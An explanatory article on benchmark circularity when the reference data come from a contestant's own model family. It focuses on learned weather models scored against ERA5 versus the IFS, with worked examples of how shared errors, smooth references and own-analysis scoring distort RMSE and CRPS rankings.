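# Benchmarks whose reference data come from a contestant's own model family: circularity, fair comparison and independent ground truth

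## What does it mean for a benchmark's answers to come from a contestant's own family?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems built for the same task. It consists of test cases, a reference and a score. The reference is the data that count as correct, and the score measures how far each system's output is from the reference. Ideally the reference would be the truth, but often nobody has enough true answers for a benchmark, so its builders use another system's output instead.

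Using another system's output as the reference works tolerably when that system is unrelated to the contestants, since its errors then affect all their scores about equally. It works less well when one contestant learned from that system, derives from it or closely resembles it. The two then tend to make the same mistakes, which the benchmark counts as right answers. Such a reference is a *related reference*. An *independent reference* is one whose errors share no source with any contestant's errors. A *model family* is a group of systems that share a developer, design, training data or parent model, and so tend to share errors. The problem occurs in weather forecasting, computer vision, data labelling and language model testing.

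### A learned weather model scored on ERA5

Weather forecasting is a well-documented case. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion and heat of the air, and the usual standard for comparison is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones. Their training data is mostly ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the global atmosphere that ECMWF computes from past observations and a 2016 version of the IFS.

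Developers of learned weather models typically train on ERA5 up to some year, run the model on a later year, and measure how closely its forecasts match ERA5 for that year. They then compare the model with the IFS. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (Ramavajjala and Mitra, 2023) points out that the learned models were optimised to predict ERA5, but the IFS was not.

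The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared 2020 forecasts of extreme heat from the IFS with those from GenCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, in the version trained on ERA5. GenCast clearly beat the IFS on every score for extremes when graded against ERA5, but the same forecasts came last of all the models compared when graded against the IFS's own estimates of the atmosphere.

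The IFS's own estimates are no more neutral than ERA5, since one of the contestants produced them. ERA5 is also related to the IFS, but a model trained directly on ERA5 is evidently closer to it than a newer IFS is. GenCast also started its forecasts from ERA5, while the IFS started from its own estimates, so each began from the reference it was closer to. The reversal therefore cannot settle which model came nearer to the actual air temperature, but it does show that a score against either reference depends on how closely a model is related to that reference as well as on its skill.

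### What the scores measure

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a widely used weather benchmark, defines two scores that recur in this field. One is the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of the difference between forecast and reference by taking the square root of the average squared difference. If a temperature forecast matches the reference on three days and misses by 4 degrees on the fourth, the squared differences are 0, 0, 0 and 16, their mean is 4, and the RMSE is 2 degrees. This is higher than the average miss of 1 degree because squaring gives large misses more weight.

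The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a whole forecast distribution against one outcome, and lower is better. Forecasters often run a model dozens of times to get a spread of possible weather, called an ensemble, and the CRPS favors a spread that is narrow and in the right place. It is the average distance between the forecast values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 18 and 22 degrees, and the reference value is 21. The distances to the reference are 3 and 1, which average 2. Two random draws differ by 4 degrees half the time and by nothing the other half, an average of 2, so the CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. A vaguer forecast, split between 16 and 24, would score 2, and a single forecast of 18 would score 3.

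Neither calculation includes the true temperature. If the air was at 20 degrees but the reference value is 21, a contestant that shares the reference's warm error and forecasts 21 gets a perfect score, while a correct forecast of 20 is given an error of 1 degree. Over many cases, the size of this advantage depends on how strongly the contestant's errors correlate with the reference's.

Developers also commonly train learned models to minimise squared error and then rank them by RMSE, which is based on the same quantity. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether this is circular too. An independent reference would not remove this overlap between training and scoring, so it is best kept separate from the question of who made the reference.

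### How an analysis is made, and what the forecast model leaves in it

ERA5 and the IFS's own estimates are both built from analyses. An analysis is a gridded estimate of the atmosphere at a given time, and most of its values are not direct measurements. Observations cover the atmosphere unevenly and contain errors, as ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation explains, so ECMWF blends them with a short forecast.

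The procedure runs in a loop. The forecast model starts from the previous analysis and runs ahead a few hours, which gives a first guess. The system then works out what each thermometer, balloon or satellite would have read if the first guess were exactly right, and compares that with the actual readings. It corrects the first guess by a fraction of the difference. The result is a weighted average whose weights depend on the typical errors of the forecast and of the observations, in the description of ECMWF's *Assimilation methods*. The corrected state is the new analysis, and the next short forecast starts from it. Training slides from the University of Reading (2026) write the step as

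$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y - h(x_b)),$$

where $x_b$ is the first guess, $y$ the observations, $h$ the calculation that turns a model state into the readings it implies, and $K$ the weight.

For example, if the first guess is 14 degrees, a thermometer reads 12 and the weight is three quarters, the analysis is 12.5. If the thermometer was right, half a degree of the forecast's 2-degree error remains in the reference. Over ocean with no instrument in reach, there is no difference to apply, so the analysis equals the first guess and keeps the full 2 degrees of error. ECMWF's actual method, four-dimensional variational assimilation, fits a stretch of model forecast to all the observations in a time window at once (12 hours for ERA5), so the model's equations also shape how the estimate changes between observations.

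The forecast model contributes most to ERA5 where observations are sparse. ERA5 draws on about 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 26 million for 2021, according to Bell (2026), in *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF*, and its quality improves as the number of observations grows. Ramavajjala and Mitra compared ERA5 with station readings from 2020 and found its largest temperature errors in West and East Asia, South America and southern Africa. The stations they used were densest in North America and Europe.

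Bell also describes a case in which the observations failed to correct the model's error. Satellite instruments have biases, so the system estimates a correction for each of them, and it needs some trusted measurements, called anchors, to do this properly. In the early 2000s there were too few anchors in the lower stratosphere. The forecast model ran too cold at that height, and with so few anchors to reveal this, the system attributed the disagreement to the satellites and adjusted their readings. The average state was off by about 0.4 kelvin, which Bell considers large, and ECMWF issued a corrected version, ERA5.1.

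### ERA5 and the IFS analysis

A reanalysis is a set of analyses for past decades, all remade with one fixed system. ECMWF updates its model once or twice a year, and each update can cause a jump in the record that has nothing to do with the weather, so it remakes the analyses instead of joining the old daily ones together. For ERA5, ECMWF froze the IFS version it used operationally from March to November 2016 and ran it at a grid spacing of 31 km (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020, *The ERA5 global reanalysis*). The series now reaches back to 1940.

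The IFS analysis is the starting point of ECMWF's daily forecasts. It comes from whichever model version is current, at about 9 km, and has to be ready in time for the forecast. Benchmarks usually use the forecast's state at hour zero instead, which differs slightly near the surface from the official archived analysis. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, expected the IFS analysis to contain smaller and stronger weather features than ERA5 and to be closer to the truth, because it has a finer grid and a newer model. This is reasonable, but Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, rightly add that both are approximations with errors of their own.

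ERA5 and the IFS analysis look much alike for average weather but can differ strikingly for extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted cases of record heat over land in 2022, meaning temperatures above the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. ERA5 had 622,799 cases and the IFS analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The IFS analysis had many more along coasts and in mountains, where ERA5's coarser grid smooths out the terrain.

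Another of their results shows how much a system gains just from being fitted to a particular reference. They took the physics-based IFS ensemble and adjusted its average and spread at each grid cell with a standard statistical correction, fitted once to the IFS analysis and once to ERA5. When scored against ERA5, the forecasts corrected to the IFS analysis did no better than the raw IFS, while those corrected to ERA5 beat both learned models in the comparison, which Google had tuned to the IFS analysis.

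### Five ways into one's own test

In the weather case, a model from the contestant's own family *produces the reference*. Any error the two models share counts as correct, with nobody in between to catch it, so we would expect this case to favour the family most.

Sometimes a model only *drafts the reference and people correct it*. Annotators miss some of the draft's errors, and they have little reason to change it where several answers would be acceptable, such as the exact edge of an object in a photograph or the wording of a translation. The reference should therefore still favour the drafting model's family, by an amount that depends on how carefully annotators check the draft and how many acceptable answers the task allows.

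A model can also *write the questions*. If it supplies the answers as well, it is producing the reference. If the answers come from elsewhere, the model's relatives should still find the questions a little easier, because a model tends to write about what it has information on, in phrasing it produces readily. The instructions could reverse this, for instance if a developer asks for questions the model itself gets wrong. In the study of record heat, ERA5 had a small role of this kind, because it determined how hot a record had to be even when the IFS analysis was the reference.

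When a task has no fixed reference answer, as with essays or open-ended advice, a model may *grade the answers*. A grader that shares a contestant's misconception will mark the resulting wrong answer as correct, and it may overrate a familiar style. Both effects favour the grader's own outputs and those of its family.

Finally, builders can use a model to *filter which questions stay in the test*, and the effect on its family depends on the rule. If they keep questions the model answers correctly, on the assumption that those questions are sound, its family gains an advantage. If they keep only questions the model fails, to make the test hard, the model scores zero on the kept set by construction, and relatives with the same weaknesses also score lower. Ramavajjala and Mitra used a mild version of the first rule when they discarded station temperatures more than 20 °C away from ERA5 to remove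 noisy readings. A limit that wide can hardly have changed the scores, but a limit of 2 °C would have removed many of the readings that showed ERA5 to be wrong.

### The difference from data leakage

Using a related reference is a different fault from data leakage, which is better known and easily confused with it. Leakage means that test cases, or information about them, got into the training data, so the score partly reflects memorization. Weather researchers guard against leakage by testing models on years outside their training data. Pangu-Weather was trained on data from 1979 to 2017, and WeatherBench 2 tests it on 2020. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) tests on 2024 rather than 2023 because the training data of one model, Aurora, included 2023. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of learned weather and climate models, allows training on ERA5 only up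 to 2014 and reserves 2015 to 2024 for testing.

All three still use ERA5 as the main reference, and ERA5 comes from one fixed system throughout. A mountain valley smoothed away by its 31 km grid in 1990 is still missing in 2024, so a model that learned to leave the valley out will score better for doing so, even on weather it has never encountered. Testing on a later year prevents leakage but doesn't remove this advantage. Some errors do change over time, because the observations change even when the system does not. ERA5's cold bias in the stratosphere had largely gone after 2006, when better anchor data arrived, so a model that learned it would gain nothing from it in 2020. Leakage can also occur without any family tie, as when a model memorises an exam that human experts wrote and marked.

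Both faults can also occur in the same experiment. ERA5's observation window at midnight (universal time) runs nine hours ahead, compared with three for the operational system, so a forecast that starts from ERA5 at midnight already contains information about the weather it is about to predict. Rasp and colleagues estimate the effect on GraphCast, another learned model, at up to 5 percent of RMSE. Starting the model from an operational analysis removes that advantage, but if ERA5 is still the reference, the model still gets credit for errors it shares with ERA5.

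## Why does sharing the reference's errors improve a score?

A forecast and a reference can both be wrong, but a benchmark only measures the distance between them. Write $T$ for the true value, $R = T + r$ for the reference and $F = T + f$ for the forecast, so that $r$ and $f$ are their errors. The truth drops out when we subtract one from the other, which leaves $F - R = f - r$. Squaring this and averaging over many test cases, with $E[\cdot]$ for the average, gives

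$$E[(F-R)^2] = E[f^2] + E[r^2] - 2E[fr].$$

On the right, $E[f^2]$ is the forecast's mean square error against the truth, which is what we want to know. $E[r^2]$ is the reference's own mean square error, which is the same for every contestant. $E[fr]$ is the average product of the two errors. That product is positive when forecast and reference are both too warm or both too cold, and negative when they err in opposite directions. A contestant that tends to repeat the reference's mistakes therefore has a large positive $E[fr]$, which lowers its score because the term is subtracted.

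If both errors average zero, $E[fr]$ equals their correlation multiplied by the true RMSEs of the forecast and the reference. So the discount depends on how large the reference's errors are as well as on how closely the contestant's errors follow them. If the reference is very accurate, the discount is small even for a closely related model.

### When the worse system wins

Now take two contestants, A and B, with errors $a$ and $b$, and score both against $R$. The reference's own term cancels, and A's mean square error minus B's is

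$$E[a^2] - E[b^2] - 2\,(E[ar] - E[br]).$$

If A is the worse system, $E[a^2] - E[b^2]$ is positive. A still gets the better score whenever

$$2\,(E[ar] - E[br]) > E[a^2] - E[b^2],$$

that is, whenever A's extra overlap with the reference's errors is worth more than B's extra accuracy. If the two overlap equally with the reference, they keep their proper order, although both scores may be too flattering.

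Suppose A's true RMSE is 1.2 degrees, B's is 1.0 and the reference's is 0.6, and all the errors average zero. Suppose also that A's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reference's, and B's have none. Then $E[ar]$ is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and A's discount is twice that, or 0.72.

| Contestant | True RMSE | Correlation with the reference's errors | Mean square error against $R$ | RMSE against $R$ |
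|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.44 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 1.08 | 1.04 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 + 0.36 − 0 = 1.36 | 1.17 |
| Perfect copy of $R$ | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0 | 0 |
| Perfect forecast of $T$ | 0 | none | 0 + 0.36 − 0 = 0.36 | 0.6 |

A wins clearly, although B is closer to the truth, because the discount of 0.72 exceeds the true difference of 0.44. Any correlation above about 0.31 would have put A ahead. With the correlation held at 0.5, B would have beaten A if the reference error had been below about 0.37 degrees.

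A perfect copy of the reference scores 0 while being 0.6 degrees from the truth, because its errors are the same as the reference's and cancel. A perfect forecast scores 0.6, all of which is the reference's error. A contestant that is already as accurate as the reference may therefore get a worse score by moving closer to the truth, because it also moves away from the reference.

### Reference errors that no contestant shares

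Errors in the reference do much less harm if they are unrelated to the contestants' errors. Hu, Dance and colleagues (2023), in *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations*, say that reference errors should ideally be unbiased and statistically independent of the forecast errors. Then $E[fr]$ is zero for every contestant, and every squared score rises by the same $E[r^2]$. In the example, A would go from 1.44 to 1.80 and B from 1.00 to 1.36. The RMSEs would be 1.34 and 1.17, which are in the right order but slightly closer together than the true values.

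Both parts of that ideal matter. If the reference were half a degree too warm for reasons unrelated to the contestants, a contestant that also happened to be too warm would have a lower measured error by coincidence.

The guarantee holds for averages over an unlimited number of cases. In a finite benchmark, random error in the reference makes the comparison noisier. If all the errors in the example were independent and normally distributed, the reference's error would raise the variance of the case-by-case difference between A's and B's squared errors by 57 percent, so the benchmark would need 57 percent more independent cases to separate A from B with the same confidence. This is a problem in weather forecasting, where the differences of interest are already small. According to an ECMWF memorandum, *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (2015), many useful improvements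 change the score by less than 0.5 percent, but a comparison over 60 forecasts can only detect changes above 1 percent in the five-day forecast.

The guarantee also depends on using squared error and may not hold for other scores, such as mean absolute error, which is what the CRPS becomes for a forecast of a single value. Suppose the reference is randomly one degree too warm or too cold, with equal probability. One system is off by half a degree every day, and another is exactly right on nine days out of ten and off by 2 degrees on the tenth. Their mean absolute errors are 0.5 and 0.2 degrees against the truth, but 1.0 and 1.1 against the reference. The ranking reverses even though neither system shares the reference's errors.

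Measurement noise in the reference data causes a related problem for forecasts that give a whole distribution. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, study the CRPS and the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. Scores of this kind are better when the forecast matches the distribution of the data used to check it. Noise makes that distribution wider than the distribution of the truth, so a forecast with too much spread can score better than one with the right spread. Naveau and Bessac also derive scores that correct for the noise, provided its distribution is known.

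### Separate references and smoother references

Scoring A and B against different references removes even the guarantee for squared error, because the reference terms no longer cancel. Let A's reference have an error of 0.3 and B's an error of 0.8, both unrelated to the contestants. A scores √(1.44 + 0.09) = 1.24 and B scores √(1.00 + 0.64) = 1.28, so A wins again, this time because B's reference was less accurate.

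Weather centres have often compared their models this way, scoring each against its own analysis. Peña and Toth (2014), in *Estimation of analysis and forecast error variances*, object that this leaves the comparison without a common standard, but they also warn that a common analysis may favour whichever system starts from similar initial conditions. Separate references leave a difference between the $E[r^2]$ terms, while a shared reference can leave a difference between the $E[fr]$ terms.

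A reference can also favour one contestant by being too smooth. Suppose the truth consists of a broad pattern plus local detail with a typical size of 1 degree, and the reference leaves the detail out. Two forecasts both get the broad pattern wrong by 1 degree, in a way unrelated to the detail. One contains no detail, so its true mean square error is 1 + 1 = 2. The other places every detail correctly, so its true mean square error is 1. Measured against the smooth reference, the first scores 1 and the second scores 2. The shared-error discount applies here too, because the missing detail is an error that the reference and the smooth forecast have in common.

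A smooth forecast has some advantage under RMSE even when scored against the truth. A forecast that puts realistic detail in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the shower it missed and once for the shower that did not happen. In the example, its mean square error would be 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 2 for a forecast with no detail. ECMWF notes in its guidance on these scores that too little variability lowers a model's RMSE, and that making a model more realistic can raise its error. An overly smooth reference adds to the smooth forecast's advantage.

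### Forecasts scored against their own analysis

Meteorologists met the problem of shared error long before learned weather models existed, because they routinely checked each forecast against a later analysis from the same system. With $K$ again the weight that the analysis gives to the observations, its error for a single temperature that a thermometer measures directly is

$$r = (1-K)\,f + K\,e,$$

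where $f$ is the error of the first guess and $e$ the thermometer's. The difference between the first guess and the analysis is $f - r = K(f - e)$, so the score shrinks along with $K$.

If the first guess has an error of 1.0 degree and the thermometer an independent error of 0.75, the best weight for the thermometer is 0.64. The analysis error is then 0.6, and the first guess scores 0.8 against the analysis instead of its true error of 1.0. Halving the weight to 0.32 raises the analysis error to 0.72 but improves the score to 0.4. With no observations, the score is a perfect 0. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020) mention this extreme case in *"Twin-analysis" verification*, a talk from the Japan Meteorological Agency. They also point out that adding observations in a poorly observed region can have the reverse effect, making the scores look worse even though the forecasts improve.

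When the weight is the best possible one, the effect has a simple size. Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, show that the error of such an analysis is uncorrelated with the correction that the observations made. If it were correlated, one could improve the analysis further by moving it toward the first guess or away from it. It follows that $E[fr] = E[r^2]$, and the mean square error of the first guess against the analysis is $E[f^2] - E[r^2]$. An unrelated reference adds its own error to the squared score, whereas the forecast's own optimal analysis subtracts it. (In the thermometer example, 1.00 − 0.36 = 0.64, the square of 0.8.)

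Bowler and colleagues also tested the effect of tuning a system with such scores. They ran a forecasting loop on a one-variable chaotic equation, where they knew the truth, and varied how large an error the loop assumed for its first guess. A larger assumed error gives the observations more weight. Over 200,000 cycles, the true forecast error was lowest when the assumed error was about 0.036, but the score against the loop's own analysis was lowest at about 0.026. A developer relying on that score would have given the observations too little weight.

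Estimates for real systems suggest that the overlap between forecast and analysis errors is large at first and fades within days. Peña and Toth examined autumn 2008 forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of the flow in the middle of the atmosphere, over the Northern Hemisphere. They estimated that the errors of a half-day forecast and of the same centre's analysis had a correlation of 0.22 for ECMWF, 0.47 for the Canadian centre, 0.56 for the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction and 0.60 for the US Navy's centre. The centres ranked in the same order by analysis error, with ECMWF the most accurate, so checking forecasts against a centre's own analysis improved the scores of the weaker systems most.

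These values are inferred from how the difference between forecast and analysis grows with lead time, the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it predicts. Peña and Toth's method assumes that the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every half-day step. If so, the Navy's correlation of 0.60 at half a day would fall to 0.36 after one day and 0.13 after two.

A simulation can measure the effect directly because its truth is known. *Spectral analysis of forecast error investigated with an observing system simulation experiment* (2015) used a 13-month run of an ECMWF model as a stand-in for the real atmosphere, generated artificial observations with realistic errors from it, and fed them to a NASA model. Checking the NASA model's forecasts against its own analyses underestimated their true errors for up to 48 hours. The underestimate was severe for humidity at about 1.5 km,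 where the apparent error variance after 24 hours was only 25 to 50 percent of the true variance, so the apparent RMSE was 50 to 71 percent of the true value. At small scales, the analysis also had too little variation in humidity, which made those errors look too small, and too much variation in temperature, which made those errors look too large.

Hotta and colleagues exposed part of the shared error without knowing the truth. They ran the Japanese system twice with the same model and observations but different starting points, which gave two equally good analyses with different random errors. They then scored one run's forecasts against its own analysis and against its twin's. The forecasts scored significantly worse against the twin for up to about two days. The difference lasted only about a day for the height of the 500 hPa level, but three days or more for temperature and humidity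 in the lower atmosphere. A day ahead, the difference in the height score was about as large as the effect of adding or removing a major satellite instrument. They suggest that developers ignore apparent losses of skill in own-analysis scores up to about one day ahead, though they admit this advice may be controversial.

At longer lead times, forecast and analysis errors may no longer correlate. The analysis then acts like an unrelated reference, and its error makes forecasts look slightly worse than they are. Bowler and colleagues found this in the Met Office's ensemble over the Southern Hemisphere, where the RMSE against the system's analyses exceeded the RMSE against observations after 60 hours.

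### Errors that more test cases do not remove

The twin experiment could separate only the random errors that a forecast and its analysis get from a common starting point. Both runs used the same model, so they also had the same systematic errors. Hotta and colleagues call this shared bias very difficult to deal with.

Averaging over more cases does not remove bias. Suppose the reference and contestant A both run 0.5 degrees too warm, and the reference has no other error. A also has a random error of 1.0 degrees, while B has no bias and a random error of 1.05. B is more accurate, with a true RMSE of 1.05 against A's 1.12. But when both are scored against the reference, A gets 1.00 because the shared bias cancels, and B gets 1.16 because the reference's bias is counted as B's error. A small test might rank them correctly by luck, but a million cases would only make the wrong order look more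 certain, since every case has the same half-degree bias.

The average bias can even be zero. If both the reference and A are 0.5 degrees too warm at night and 0.5 degrees too cold by day, neither has any bias over a full day, but the product of their errors is positive at every hour, and A's score improves by as much as before. Such errors are realistic. In *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors*, Bonavita (2021) examined the corrections that observations made to ECMWF's forecast model during August 2019. He found a 24-hour cycle in them, strongest near the surface, and traced it to a daily cycle in the model's own errors.

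A learned model can pick up such errors without containing any of the physics that caused them. Training it to minimise squared error against $R$ pulls each forecast toward the average value of $R$ for the given inputs, which is the average truth plus the average reference error for those inputs. Random errors in the reference mostly cancel over a large training set, but the model learns a recurring error, such as a warm bias in the same valley every winter night, along with the weather. A bias learned this way can remain at every lead time, whereas the overlap that comes from a common starting point fades within days. The benefit to the score from sharing the bias becomes a smaller part of the total as the forecast's other errors grow.

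## Which weather analysis should a forecast be scored against?

WeatherBench 2 scores models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, but it scores the IFS against the IFS's own analysis, taken from the hour-zero states of its forecasts. Rasp and colleagues chose this rule because the IFS would otherwise start at a disadvantage. A learned model that starts from ERA5 matches ERA5 exactly at hour zero, while the IFS starts from a different analysis and so already has an error against ERA5.

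The handicap can be large. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, list scores of the IFS ensemble against ERA5 for 2022. For temperature at the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up, the RMSE of the ensemble's average was 0.71 degrees at hour zero, 0.77 after one day and 1.62 after five. Measured this way, a one-day forecast looks hardly worse than the state it started from. The same paper gives the CRPS of the IFS ensemble against each of the two references:

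| Quantity | Lead time | CRPS against the IFS analysis | CRPS against ERA5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa level | 1 day | 2.1 m | 2.4 m | 14% |
| Height of the 500 hPa level | 5 days | 11.6 m | 11.7 m | 1% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 1 day | 0.31 K | 0.38 K | 23% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 5 days | 0.75 K | 0.77 K | 3% |
| Temperature at 2 m | 1 day | 0.30 K | 0.41 K | 37% |
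| Temperature at 2 m | 5 days | 0.55 K | 0.61 K | 11% |

Rasp and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the 2020 forecasts. The gap between scores against the two references shrinks with lead time, but it persists for 2-metre temperature, probably because of a bias between the IFS analysis and ERA5.

The rule removes this handicap, but the contestants no longer share a reference. Each is scored against a different analysis and isn't penalized for errors it shares with that analysis, and nothing ensures that this advantage is equal for both. The references may also differ in how hard they are to match. IFS forecasts contain more small-scale variation than ERA5, probably because of their finer grid, so the IFS has to predict a rougher field. WeatherBench 2 averages everything onto a 1.5-degree grid (about 170 km at the equator) before scoring, which removes some but not all of that difference.

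Rainfall is an exception, because an hour-zero state contains no accumulated rain. WeatherBench 2 scores every model's rainfall forecasts against ERA5, and Rasp and colleagues call the resulting scores a placeholder until better rainfall data are available.

Their charts also show an effect of how ERA5 is built. The learned models' errors relative to the IFS, plotted every six hours, zigzag. ERA5 fits its estimates to observations in 12-hour windows that begin at 09 and 21 universal time. A forecast from midnight to 06 stays inside one window, so a learned model only has to imitate the version of the IFS that produced ERA5. Between 06 and 12 the forecast crosses into the next window, where new observations have corrected the state. The model then has to predict that correction too, so the error jumps. Scoring every 12 hours, as many papers do, hides the pattern.

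### What the weather services prescribe

Weather services have long scored forecasts this way, and WeatherBench 2 closely follows the procedures of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, and of centres such as ECMWF. ECMWF, which hosts the WMO's lead centre for these scores, refers to the WMO's manual on global forecasting systems for the official rules. In 2011 the WMO approved a revision that standardised much of the calculation. According to ECMWF (2011), the revision moved the scoring grid from 2.5 to 1.5 degrees, defined how to interpolate to that grid without extra smoothing, and introduced a common climatology, the record of normal conditions used as a baseline in some scores. Centres do not all use the same analysis, however, and Gupta and colleagues describe scoring against one's own analysis as the WMO standard for physics-based models.

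The same rules, ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements*, require forecast errors to be calculated against both an analysis and observations, with some exceptions for sea-level pressure. Grid points in an analysis are weighted roughly by the area they represent, while all observations are weighted equally, so regions with many stations have more influence on the observation scores.

Even the check against observations can depend on the centre's own system. ECMWF's (2012) draft revision of the procedures recommends that centres leave out observations that their own analysis rejected. This removes faulty readings, but it can also remove correct readings that disagree strongly with the centre's model.

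ECMWF scores its forecasts against both analyses and observations. Its slides show that when it upgraded the IFS in July 2017, it published one scorecard against each. It also routinely compares its forecasts with weather balloons, surface stations and buoys. *Use of forecast departures in verification against observations* (Dahoui, Radnoti and colleagues, 2016) describes extending this comparison to all the quality-checked observations that the analysis system uses. But one of ECMWF's two primary headline scores relies on analyses alone. ECMWF defines it as the lead time at which the correlation between the forecast and the analysis of 500 hPa height falls to 80 percent, after subtracting normal conditions from both.

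A weather centre can reasonably compare new and old versions of its model by scoring both against its own analysis, provided it also checks them against observations. Comparing a learned model with a physics-based one is different, because the two models relate differently to each analysis. WeatherBench 2 adopted the weather services' practice of scoring against analyses but left station observations for a later version.

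### A blurrier analysis is easier to match

Scoring a forecast against its own analysis is riskier when the analysis comes from a neural network. HealDA, a system from NVIDIA and its partners, turns 24 hours of satellite and conventional observations into a global atmospheric state without a first guess from a forecast model. Its developers trained it to reproduce ERA5, but like other networks trained this way, it produces smoother fields than ERA5, at least for temperature and humidity.

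Gupta and colleagues used HealDA to test how a smooth reference affects the CRPS. They scored three ensembles of forecasts for 2022 against ERA5 and again against HealDA's analyses. One was the IFS ensemble. The other two came from FourCastNet 3, a learned model trained on ERA5, with one started from ERA5 and the other from HealDA.

For humidity at 700 hPa, about 3 km up, the IFS ensemble and the ERA5-started forecasts scored about the same against ERA5. The HealDA-started forecasts were about 18 hours behind, so their error after two days was as large as the others' error after two days and 18 hours. The same forecasts from all three ensembles scored better against HealDA's analyses, by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. The IFS ensemble, which has no connection with HealDA, also improved, so the gain came more from the smoothness of the reference than from a shared model family.

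The results were different for the height of the 500 hPa level. HealDA's analyses of it contain slightly too much small-scale noise, and scoring against them left the results unchanged or marginally worse. This variable consists mostly of large-scale patterns, so smoothing removes little, and Gupta and colleagues consider its scores much harder to inflate with a blurred reference.

Gupta and colleagues then compared the HealDA-started and ERA5-started runs of FourCastNet 3, first using ERA5 as the reference for both. Starting from HealDA made the forecasts worse for most variables. When they scored each of the same forecasts against its own analysis, as under the WMO rule, the HealDA-started forecasts appeared up to about 20 percent better for temperature and humidity in parts of the upper atmosphere.

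The CRPS ranks forecasts properly only when they are all scored against the same outcome. Suppose a system's analysis always showed the average weather for the date, and every member of its ensemble always forecast that average. Its CRPS against its own analysis would be zero, a perfect score, even though it never predicted a departure from the average. Real analyses are nowhere near this extreme, but any smoothing also pushes the score toward zero.

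Gupta and colleagues apply this criticism to Huracan, another learned system that goes from observations to forecasts. Its developers reported that it matched or beat the IFS ensemble on most variables and lead times, with each system scored against its own analysis, and they published no comparison against ERA5. At one day, Huracan's CRPS for 2-metre temperature was about 0.23 degrees, against 0.30 for the IFS ensemble. Its CRPS for 500 hPa height was worse, at about 2.5 m against 2.1 m. Gupta and colleagues read Huracan's values off its charts, and the two systems' scores come from different years. Huracan did better on temperature and humidity and worse on height, which is the pattern a smooth reference would produce. That makes the criticism plausible, but Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on HealDA's analyses, not Huracan's, so it is unclear how much of Huracan's advantage is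 real.

Shifts of 12 to 24 hours are large for this field. Gupta and colleagues estimate that a 24-hour gain in forecast skill is equivalent to about a decade of traditional model development. Other details of the set-up have smaller effects. FourCastNet 3 gained 3 to 6 hours of lead time when it started from ERA5 at 00 or 12 UTC, when ERA5 uses observations from further into the future, rather than at 06 or 18 UTC.

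They recommend comparing systems against one fixed reference that no machine-learning system produced, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or observations, and reporting own-analysis scores only as supplementary diagnostics. A common reference makes CRPS values comparable, but it is not necessarily neutral. HealDA was trained to reproduce ERA5 and FourCastNet 3 to forecast it, so ERA5 is not independent of either. This seems to matter near the ground in their own results. For one-day forecasts of 2-metre temperature, HealDA with FourCastNet 3 tied with the IFS ensemble at 0.30 degrees when each system was scored against its own analysis. When both were scored against ERA5, it was ahead, with 0.39 degrees against 0.41. The switch to ERA5 also reduced its deficit at 850 hPa from 0.03 to 0.01 degrees. By the fifth day, the IFS led by 0.03 degrees at 2 metres under either method.

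### When the training loss is also the score

Even if all models were scored against the same reference, many learned models would still have an advantage on RMSE because they were trained to minimize squared error. A physics-based model has no training loss and runs its equations to produce one realistic weather state, regardless of the metric.

The best forecast to issue depends on how it will be scored, even when the forecaster's knowledge is the same. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a two-thirds chance of 18 degrees and a one-third chance of 24. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 20 degrees, even though the forecaster is sure that it will not be 20. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is 18. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* that the score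 should be announced in advance so that everyone can aim for it. In weather forecasting, this gives learned models an advantage because, unlike physics-based models, they can be trained on the announced score.

They show the problem with a simulation. They generated 10,000 outcomes that depend on a hidden weather state and made four forecasts from that state: the state itself, the average outcome for that state, the median outcome and the 90th percentile. All four contain the same information, because each rises whenever the others rise. But their RMSEs were 10.0, 7.6, 7.8 and 12.5. The average scored best on RMSE, the median on mean absolute error, and the 90th percentile on a score designed for that percentile.

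Gneiting and colleagues' solution is to give every model the same statistical recalibration before scoring it. They call the result the potential CRPS. For one model, one variable, one lead time and one grid point, they collect the forecasts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for a whole year and the matching reference values $y_1, \dots, y_n$. They then replace each single-number forecast $x_i$ by a probability distribution $\hat F_i$, chosen to make the average CRPS over the year as low as possible. There is one constraint: a higher forecast must never lead to a distribution that is shifted toward lower values. The potential CRPS is the average score of these distributions,

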